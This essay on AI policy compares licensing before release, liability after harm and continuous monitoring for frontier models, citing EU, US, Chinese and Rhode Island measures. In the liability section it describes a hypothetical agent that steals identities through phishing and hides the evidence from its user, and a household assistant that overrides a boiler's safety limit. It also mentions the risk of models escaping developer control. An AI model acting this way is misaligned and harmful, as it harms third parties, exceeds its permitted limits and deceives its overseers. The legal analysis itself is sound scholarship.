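# Licensing Before Release, Liability After Harm, or Continuous Monitoring for General-Purpose AI Models

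## Three moments at which law can act on an AI model

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products, so its maker cannot list its uses in advance. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Governments can try to limit harm from these models at three moments. They can forbid release until an authority permits it (licensing), make someone pay after harm has happened (liability), or impose a continuing duty to observe the model in use, report incidents, reassess the risk and act on it (continuous monitoring). Lawyers call rules that apply before harm *ex ante* and rules that respond to it *ex post*.

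The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a precise list of tasks is not feasible. As a proxy, they count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess does not qualify, even if its training used ten times that many operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and heavier duties apply to it.

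### From the training run to other people's products

The developer (the company that trains the model) first collects and cleans data. In pre-training, it then trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and rewards for good answers. It alternates post-training with tests until the model meets its specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes these steps and adds that they often overlap.

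By this point people inside the company can already use the model, and outsiders usually know little about how they use it. Release comes later, if at all, and gives others access to the model itself, either through the developer's servers or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Deployment means putting a finished product into use. The deployer is often a different company, such as one that builds a customer-service chatbot on another developer's model.

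Others may also change the model after release by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. This can adapt it to reading X-rays or give it a friendlier tone. The European Commission treats the company that does this as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, which as a rule of thumb means that it took more than a third of the original training compute. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed an open-weight model's capabilities with modest data and far less than a third of the compute.

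So a rule about "release" has to specify which event counts. The Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin when the large pre-training run starts, and treats everything the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. A model reaches the market when customers can first download it, call it over the internet or use it inside an app. Purely internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. The boundaries are even less clear for agents, which are systems that plan and carry out many steps with little supervision. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the risks from agents are not confined to separate stages, and tests before deployment are a poor guide to how agents behave in operation.

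### Who acts, on what evidence, and who has to prove what

Four questions separate the three timings.

| | Licensing | Liability | Continuous monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts? | An authority, on the developer's application | The injured party, then a court | The developer, with an authority supervising |
| On what evidence? | Tests and forecasts from before release | An injury that has happened | Incidents, patterns of use, repeated tests |
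| Who bears the burden of proof? | The developer, who must show that release is acceptable | Usually the claimant, who must show harm and its cause | The developer must report; the authority usually needs grounds to restrict the model |
| What is the sanction? | No release, and penalties for releasing anyway | Damages | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with new models. Under licensing, a model stays off the market if its safety is in doubt. Under liability, victims bear the loss if they can't prove their case. Under monitoring, the model normally stays in use during an investigation.

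Liability has two main forms. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took too little care, so the claimant has to show what proper care would have been. Under strict liability, the injurer pays no matter how careful it was. Neither helps much against a judgment-proof party, one whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause.

These labels describe when the law steps in, but it may influence developers earlier. A developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to test its model before anyone is hurt. For that reason, *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) treats tort liability (the duty to compensate for wrongful injury) as partly preventive and partly responsive. It classifies licensing and compulsory testing as preventive and incident reporting as responsive.

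European law provides a working example of monitoring. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents without undue delay. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and under *Article 93* the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal here means ending or restricting access to a model already released, by the developer's choice or an authority's order. Providers also bear part of the burden of proof, since a provider that wants to escape the systemic-risk category must produce the evidence that its model does not belong there.

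A rule amounts to licensing only if the developer must wait for an authority's approval before going ahead. Registration and notification duties let the developer proceed without an answer. For example, the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can be due before training ends, but it is not an application for permission. Disclosure rules oblige a developer to publish facts but let it decide whether to release the model. Compulsory testing also leaves that decision to the developer, unless the law forbids release until an authority has accepted the results. An "open-source licence" is a copyright permission that the developer grants to users, so it is not a licence in this sense.

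A licence can carry later conditions, such as incident reports, periodic renewal or the possibility of revocation, and a regime of that kind combines licensing with monitoring. A regulator's fine punishes the breach of a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt, and compensates nobody, so it is not liability in the sense used here.

### Two ways in which risk appears only after release

The first is a hidden capability, which is one that the tests before a model's release did not show. Users bring it out by elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do with better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a harmless example in which two systems get a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One system answers immediately with "sugar cube". The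 other writes out its reasoning first, considers a pencil and a candle, and then answers "coffee bean". These are different systems, and developers train reasoning systems to reason, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of computing time. Still, a tester who had seen only quick answers would have recorded "cannot solve riddles of this kind", and that record would have become outdated even though the riddle stayed the same.

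The second is a known capability put to an unforeseen use. Suppose a developer tests a model's conversation thoroughly, finds it fluent and polite, and sells it for customer service. Another company then builds a companion app on the unchanged model, and lonely people talk to it for hours a day. Companion apps now have tens of millions of users, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small share of users show increased loneliness and less social contact. Even a perfect test of conversational skill would not have predicted this, because the effect depends on who is talking to the model, for how long, and what they would otherwise be doing.

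The distinction matters for law because the remedies differ. Better testing can reduce the number of hidden capabilities, though how far is disputed. It does much less about unforeseen uses, which someone has to imagine beforehand or observe afterwards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and they report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. In practice the two sources also occur together. A deployer who connects a model to a browser and a payment account draws out new abilities and creates a new use for them.

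### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that a society cannot predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects are plain, the technology is often too deeply embedded to control easily. Chesterman (2023) applies this to AI and concludes that the real question is when to regulate, rather than whether. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

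Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse, because models change fast, work opaquely and spread across sectors. That is plausible, but the dilemma has not made other technologies impossible to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the law professor Edward Parson, reviews some forty years of experience with technological risk and finds that the strongest version of the dilemma is false. Governments acted on car pollution only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they could still control it because the harm came from pollutants that scientists could measure. With nuclear power and aviation, knowledge of rare disasters was poor, but control was strong because there were relatively few facilities, competent operators and several layers of protection.

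Parson found the worst prospects where a technology has versatile capabilities and the harm depends on how people choose to use them, or where one name covers a loose collection of techniques. He puts artificial intelligence in the second group. A frontier model seems to fit two of his categories at different stages. Before release it resembles a nuclear plant, because few organisations can afford to build one and an authority would know whom to inspect. After an open-weight release it is closer to his example of the $200 gene-editing kit, which thousands of hobbyists can use at home. People learn more about what the model does just as they lose control over it. For such cases, Parson advises accepting controls under greater uncertainty and designing them so that authorities can tighten or loosen them as they learn.

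Learning from experience is safe only if the harm can be undone. If a chatbot quotes customers the wrong refund, the company can pay the difference and correct the system, so finding the fault this way costs fairly little. But no one can undo a death, or the harm to an election that cannot be held again. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore see more value in prevention where harm is irreversible, and also where it is fast, as in an attack on critical infrastructure, because a remedy may come too late to help. Parson similarly says that, in the successes he describes, letting controls lag behind and catch up worked only where the environment could withstand the delay without collapsing.

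Both the injury an AI model causes and the model's release may be irreversible. Even a small, curable injury will keep recurring if it comes from an open-weight model that nobody can recall. Both kinds of irreversibility favour acting early, but doing so is still difficult because prevention requires predicting the harm. For a technology with so many uses, the prediction may be wrong or the resulting rule far too broad.

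### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute over timing depends on questions of fact, and the first is how much tests before release reveal. If they show most of what a model can do, a licensing authority can base its decision on them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated advance assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that arise only in real use, and calls for more attention to remedies after harm occurs. By contrast, *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, who argue that advance rules let society shape the design of AI systems and may prevent injuries that a court could only compensate.

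Licensing also delays a model's benefits along with its risks, and the people who would have benefited rarely know it. Preventive regimes add procedures on top of the laws that companies already face, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues. The paper expects enforcement after the fact to remain the main way of policing illegal conduct enabled by AI, but it opposes using tort liability to make frontier developers pay for the harm they cause others.

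Lawsuits work only if whoever caused the harm can be made to pay, which the economist Steven Shavell listed as one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation. A victim has to work out whether the developer, the deployer or the user is responsible and trace the injury to something that party did, and the party must have enough money to pay. Meanwhile the victim bears the loss, whereas the cost of preventive rules falls first on developers and then on their customers.

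How quickly people notice harm matters most for monitoring. When a payment system fails, customers complain within hours. But a lending model that is slightly unfair to one group may run for years before anyone compares enough decisions to detect the unfairness, and each borrower may have lost too little to sue.

Finally, noticing a problem is of little use unless somebody can withdraw the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off access, but doing so breaks every product that customers have built on it. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but existing copies will keep running.

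## The case for a licence before release

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a government's last reliable chance to stop one comes before its release. This was one of the reasons for the first prominent proposals to license frontier models, in 2023. OpenAI advocated licensing that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of AI regulation by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to make a deployed model reliably safe, and a model's capabilities can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and ways to enforce the standards, the strongest of which was a licence.

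### The steps of a licensing regime

The law must first define which models need a licence, and most proposals do this by computing power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes later substantial modifications (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) accepts that a threshold based on capabilities would be more direct, but points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even deployment. A developer does, however, know roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts.

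The law must then specify what the licence permits. A licence for the developer covers its staff, security and procedures. It can last for years, but it reveals little about any particular model. The authority decides on a licence for a training run before the model exists, so it has only forecasts to go on, but it can still prevent theft or dangerous use inside the company. A licence for release lets the authority test a finished model, but by then the developer has spent the money, its staff may have been using the model for months, and refusal is most expensive.

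Belfield would introduce these controls in phases. Developers would first notify the government of planned training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually they might need advance approval, as some rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments already do. Security rules would tighten at the same time. Belfield cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND and reports that in 2024 no company met the third level, which is supposed to stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders. In a further phase, regulators could decide whether to authorise the release of potentially high-risk models.

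To apply, the developer submits evidence, which may consist of test results or include a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to produce such cases. If a developer wants to sell access to a model with extensive biological knowledge, its main claim might be that the model will not materially help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. It could support this by showing that amateurs with the model did no better at laboratory planning than amateurs with a search engine. Or it could accept that the model contains the knowledge and argue that filters keep it from users, citing evidence that paid testers tried for weeks to get past them and failed.

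Each argument relies on assumptions that the developer has to state, for example that its testers were as skilled as real attackers and that nobody will steal the model. The reviewer looks for the weakest assumption. A test score alone gives the reviewer much less to dispute, because the developer has not explained why the result should be reassuring. A safety case also applies only to a particular form of release. If the developer wanted to publish the same model for download, the argument from filters would fail, since anyone with a copy can remove the filters.

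The authority can then grant the licence, refuse it or require more work first. In Belfield's scheme, that work could include further tests, stronger safeguards or more post-training. The authority could also attach conditions, such as starting with a small group of vetted customers or reporting incidents within a fixed time. To renew the licence, the developer must defend its safety case again, either on a set date or after a major change such as giving the model new tools. The authority can also revoke the licence, but this does not remove copies that others have already downloaded.

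A licensing authority also has to find developers who never apply. Belfield would rely on control of the supply of advanced chips, because many steps in making them involve only one to three companies in the world. Governments could deny large quantities of chips to any developer that refused oversight. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not respond in time might be running undeclared training. The test would not reveal the content of the chip's work. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme becomes less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training let developers build frontier models without huge concentrations of chips.

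### Why advocates want a gate

The argument starts from harms that nobody can undo or pay for, such as a pandemic started with a model's help. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. At most laboratories, they write, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. For now, they ask only that laboratories publish who has the power to stop a system, which is a much milder request than a licence. They leave contracts and laws for later.

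Advocates also want the developer to carry the burden of proof, because it has the best access to the model. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that licensing agencies should require firms to demonstrate that a high-risk system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable before anyone deploys it. Their main concern is ordinary injustice rather than catastrophe. They argue that reactive law has let foreseeable harms fall on vulnerable people who had little or no recourse. For example, a rejected job applicant can't inspect the software that rejected her, but its maker can run it on thousands of test applications before selling it.

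Licensing also requires developers to produce evidence of safety before release. A developer that is free to release its model has a commercial reason to stop testing on launch day, and one more test might uncover a problem that delays the launch or later helps a claimant in court. Under a licence, missing evidence delays the launch, so the developer has a reason to produce it. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of one of the current US proposals, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should be able to show evidence of careful preparation before large numbers of people start using their most powerful systems.

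Voluntary promises could in principle do the same job as a licence, but a company can rewrite a promise it made to itself. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders notes in a statement that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards. It accuses all three of failing to back this up with meaningful action, though this is a campaigner's judgement. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations ask for binding standards set by government and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

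Competition is, I think, a stronger reason to doubt voluntary restraint than bad faith.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a laboratory can slow only its own work, so a company that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer. A licence requirement applies to every developer in the country at once, but it reaches developers abroad only if their governments adopt similar rules or they want to sell in the licensing country.

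Belfield expects the burden to be modest, since only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That estimate dates from 2024, and developers now release major models more often, so an authority would face more applications and have less time for each.

### China's filing system

China already runs something close to a licensing regime. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms if their public services could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The rules exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

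The provider tests its own service and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials there review the file and try out the service before the national office completes the filing. A provider that needs a filing cannot lawfully launch without it, so it works much like a licence for release, although the Chinese term means "filing" rather than "permission".

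A technical document of February 2024 lists 31 risks and requires providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When a model is tested on a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The last requirement prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

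According to the regulator, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and the total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. A government can therefore require approval before release without stopping releases. The figures leave out applications that failed or that providers abandoned, so they cannot be used to judge how strict the process is. The system is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because many of its tests concern political content, discrimination and other things that an examiner can judge by reading an answer. Testing whether a model could help an expert attack a power grid is much harder.

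### Permission or a power to block in the United States

The American proposals of 2026 differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If tests cannot settle whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market, because the developer needs approval before release. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

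The same model would probably go on sale under the draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. The government could block it only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

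A narrow test gives developers predictability and makes it harder for a government to block a model for political reasons. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, which knows less than the developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson called its proposals "sensible policies".

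The Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar falls between these two. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That would shift some of the burden back to the developer, though the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have.

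The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, Hashim and colleagues report. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

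The United States once faced the same choice with medicines, between requiring permission and giving the regulator a power to block. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for the sedative thalidomide and repeatedly sent it back as incomplete, restarting the 60-day period each time. She had no proof that the drug caused birth defects, and that evidence emerged in Europe while the application was still pending. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic clearance and required the FDA's positive approval. Kelsey had stopped the drug under the weaker rule only because she was persistent and the law let her treat thin evidence as a reason to wait, which she could not have done if it had required proof of imminent harm.

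The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) resembles licensing but would only make testing compulsory. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models above 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill's text on congress.wiki forbids developers from deploying a model if they have not met their duties under the programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. But developers meet those duties by taking part and handing over information, so a model with bad results could still go on sale.

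The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House), from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligent systems and pause other advanced AI development until Congress passes safety rules, MeriTalk reports. Developers could not apply for permission under the bill. A new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office.

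None of these proposals had become law by 5 December 2026. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Sanders presented the ban on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Talks on the Senate draft had stalled by the end of that month, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Anthropic's draft had no announced sponsor, and the company said it would rewrite the passage overriding state laws (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

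### Can a regulator recognise acceptable risk?

Critics object that a licensing authority would have no sound way to tell acceptable from unacceptable risk. American aviation guidance treats a catastrophic failure as acceptable only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can support such an estimate with failure rates for pumps, sensors and engines. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a frontier model would help a terrorist succeed, so a developer that put a precise probability in its licence application would mostly be guessing.

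Advocates can reply that a regulator can decide without a single number, by asking whether the model gives an amateur more help than existing tools do and whether the assumptions in the safety case survive hostile questioning. Medicines regulators also work without a fixed number of acceptable deaths. They tolerate severe side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill.

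This is a reasonable answer for a short list of severe hazards, but it still leaves a lot to judgement, and two competent reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same file. Liability and monitoring have the same problem, since a court in a negligence case must decide how much care was enough, and a monitoring authority must decide when a risk justifies withdrawal. Both decide later and usually with better evidence, but that is an advantage only if the harm so far has been bearable.

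### A product without a defined use

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raise a deeper problem with applying approval regulation to AI. Under approval regulation, a government requires a minimum of experiments and bases the licence at least partly on them. A drug company asks for approval of a particular molecule, at a particular dose, for a particular disease, so a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who don't. For a general-purpose model, it is unclear even whether the product is the trained parameters, the model with its filters, or the finished app.

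Carpenter and Ezell see other ways in which FDA-style approval fits AI poorly. Regulators cannot assign meaningful probabilities to the possible harms, a problem economists call Knightian uncertainty. The risks can spread from one system or user to others, whereas a drug's side effects mostly stay with the patient. Responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users, so the applicant may not control the conduct that causes the harm. Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of the FDA would work badly, but they do not rule out approval. In their view, experience with other AI rules and better tests could remove some of the obstacles.

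One reply is to define the product more narrowly. A licence could cover a particular model with particular safeguards and a particular means of access, and a substantial change would need a new application. The authority could also limit its review to a few hazards, such as biological weapons, that matter whatever the customer is building, so it would not have to list every use.

Drug approval is also less strict than the comparison suggests. American doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for diseases that the FDA never considered, and they often do. Approval is useful even though it covers only some of a drug's eventual uses. But anyone who defends it this way must accept that patients will take the drug in ways that nobody tested before approval.

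Malgieri and Pasquale would avoid part of the problem by licensing AI in high-risk fields, where an examiner can ask whether a system is accurate and fair for its purpose. Their approach would bring in far more applicants than a licence for frontier models, and it depends on the regulator listing the right fields. A regulator that thought of hiring, credit and medicine could easily have left out companionship. Examiners who reviewed only biological weapons risks would also have passed the model behind a companion app without considering loneliness.

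## The case for liability after harm

A court doesn't have to foresee that a companion app may harm its users, because a user who becomes ill can sue afterward. But supporters of liability care at least as much about deterrence, since the prospect of paying damages may lead developers to prevent injuries that no official has thought of.

### How a future lawsuit changes a decision today

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm. Expected damages, the chance multiplied by the harm, are $10 million. The developer can buy rounds of testing and repair at $1 million each.

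| Rounds bought | Chance of harm | Expected damages | Saved by the latest round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | $10 million | |
| 1 | 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2 | 3% | $3 million | $2 million |
| 3 | 2.5% | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |

A developer that must pay for the harm buys two rounds but not the third, which would cost more than it saved in expected damages. In general, the developer minimises x + p(x)D, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of harm and D is the damages. It stops spending when one more dollar of care would reduce expected damages by one dollar.

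Stopping there is also best for society, provided that D covers the whole harm and victims always collect. If only one victim in three wins in court, the second round saves the developer only about $0.67 million, so it stops after the first. A judgment-proof developer likewise leaves out damages it could never pay. Statistics on past lawsuits are needed to judge how closely real companies follow this calculation.

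A court applying negligence might decide that two rounds of testing were proper care. The developer would then pay for two rounds and owe nothing if the harm happened anyway. Under strict liability it would also pay for two rounds, but it would face $3 million in expected damages. Both rules therefore produce the same amount of testing but can lead to different decisions about release. If the model would earn $4 million, a developer under negligence spends $2 million on testing, releases the model and keeps $2 million. Under strict liability, releasing it would lose $1 million on average, so the developer holds the model back or redesigns it.

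In principle, a negligence court could ask whether releasing the model was itself careless. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025), a law professor at Touro University, doubts that courts would. He points out that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, he expects courts to check whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques. If those techniques are inadequate for a very capable model, a company could use all of them, release the model and owe nothing for the harm it causes.

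Strict liability can also stop a release that was worth having. The model that earns $4 million, for example, might be worth $10 million to its users. Weil thinks such fears are overstated, because a technology as valuable as its supporters expect will attract investment even if developers pay for the harm, just as power stations can pay for their pollution. That is plausible for a company that charges for access, but less convincing for one that gives its model away, since it would pay for the harm and collect little of the benefit.

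### Why disagreement about risk may favour liability

Weil argues that disagreement about AI's risks strengthens the case for liability, which requires no prior consensus. A legislature can pass a strict licensing law only if enough of its members agree that the risk justifies the cost, and neither legislators nor experts agree on that for AI. Under liability, developers pay little if the optimists are right and few people are harmed, but a lot if the pessimists are right. Developers that expect to pay a lot will spend more on safety now.

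Liability after harm moves the task of forecasting risk from the legislature to the developer, which usually knows more about its own model. But a developer that considers a danger negligible will spend almost nothing on preventing it, and no court will correct the mistake until somebody is hurt. When people disagree about the risks, liability therefore works best if harms are small and frequent enough for an overconfident developer to learn from the first few judgments.

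The developer's knowledge also matters in choosing precautions. A developer might change the model's architecture, pay for research into how the model works internally, or have its own staff use the model widely before anyone else does. A regulator would have to know which of these works before requiring it. Weil adds that a company facing a list of requirements has little reason to exceed them, whereas a company facing damages gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

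That incentive continues after release. Weil argues that approval, by contrast, gives a company only limited reason to keep investing in safety once it has its permit. Renewals and the threat of revocation reduce this difference, but a licence holder still has less reason to fix a fault that its licence conditions don't cover.

He emphasizes harm to third parties. Users who dislike a model's faults can switch to a competitor, which gives the developer some reason to protect them. Someone who receives a fraudulent email from a stranger's agent can't put the same pressure on the developer, because they aren't the one paying for the agent.

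### An agent that turns to identity theft

In Weil's main example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent determines that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal identities. It also hides the evidence, so even a careful user would not prevent or notice the thefts.

Existing Rhode Island law makes it hard for the victim to get compensation. The user was not careless, and nobody can sue the agent because it is not a legal person. The victim can sue the developer, but must prove that it failed to adopt a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. If nobody yet knows how to train this behaviour out of a model reliably, there may be no such precaution, and the victim bears the loss.

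Under Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, a victim would have to prove only that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay, no matter how careful it had been.

The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and it protects only people who were not using the model. Since fraud and some other torts depend on intent, courts would presume that the AI system had the intent they would infer from a human who behaved the same way. The developer could contest this presumption with evidence, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

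The developer could defend itself by showing that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or that it merely performed worse than its user expected, in a way that would not be negligent in a human. For example, if an agent that screens a landlord's post missed a forgery that would have fooled any competent clerk, its developer would owe nothing.

The bill thus holds the developer strictly liable, but only if the model's conduct was wrongful. Similarly, an employer such as a haulage firm pays when its driver crashes through carelessness, even if it hired and trained him well, but not when no careful driver could have avoided the crash. A developer is not excused because a hidden capability surprised it. However, it is strictly liable only if the agent's conduct surprised the user and any intermediary. The bill would do nothing for a lonely person who uses a companion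 app, both because that person is a user and because the chatbot may have done nothing that would be a tort if a human friend did it.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) rewrites the proposal to drop the thresholds for computing power and cost and to protect users. In return, the two defences would also defeat claims under existing law. A developer whose model behaved as well as a competent human could escape even a claim that the developer's testing was negligent. Neither version has become law. A committee held the Senate bill for further study in March 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025), and BillTrack50 records the same outcome for the 2026 proposal a year later.

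### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive it replaces still covers older ones. An update that substantially modifies an older model can bring it under the new rules.

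The rules cover software however the customer gets it, including a model that runs on the developer's servers. The preamble states that courts should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody developed or supplied it in the course of a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

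A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new rules remove that defense if the defect was caused by software under the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so the developer of a hosted model keeps it as long as the service runs. A developer that has only posted a model for download has a better argument that its control has ended.

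The evidence is usually on the developer's computers, so the Directive helps claimants get it. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure, and the judge can require the developer to present the material in an understandable form. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and they don't have to explain the AI system's inner workings. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

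Under the Directive, people can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify on their own, and companies cannot claim at all. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money. The identity theft victims Weil describes would probably get nothing for their emptied bank accounts. A companion-app user diagnosed with depression could bring a claim, but she would have to link the illness to a defect.

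### The defect that nobody could have found

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The outcome of a case about hidden capabilities depends on this defence.

Suppose a household assistant finds an undocumented maintenance command in a boiler, overrides the temperature limit and scalds someone. Its developer had tested the model and seen no such behaviour. The court considers the most advanced knowledge that was accessible to anyone, rather than what the developer knew. If a published elicitation method would have revealed the behaviour, the defence fails even if the developer had never heard of the method.

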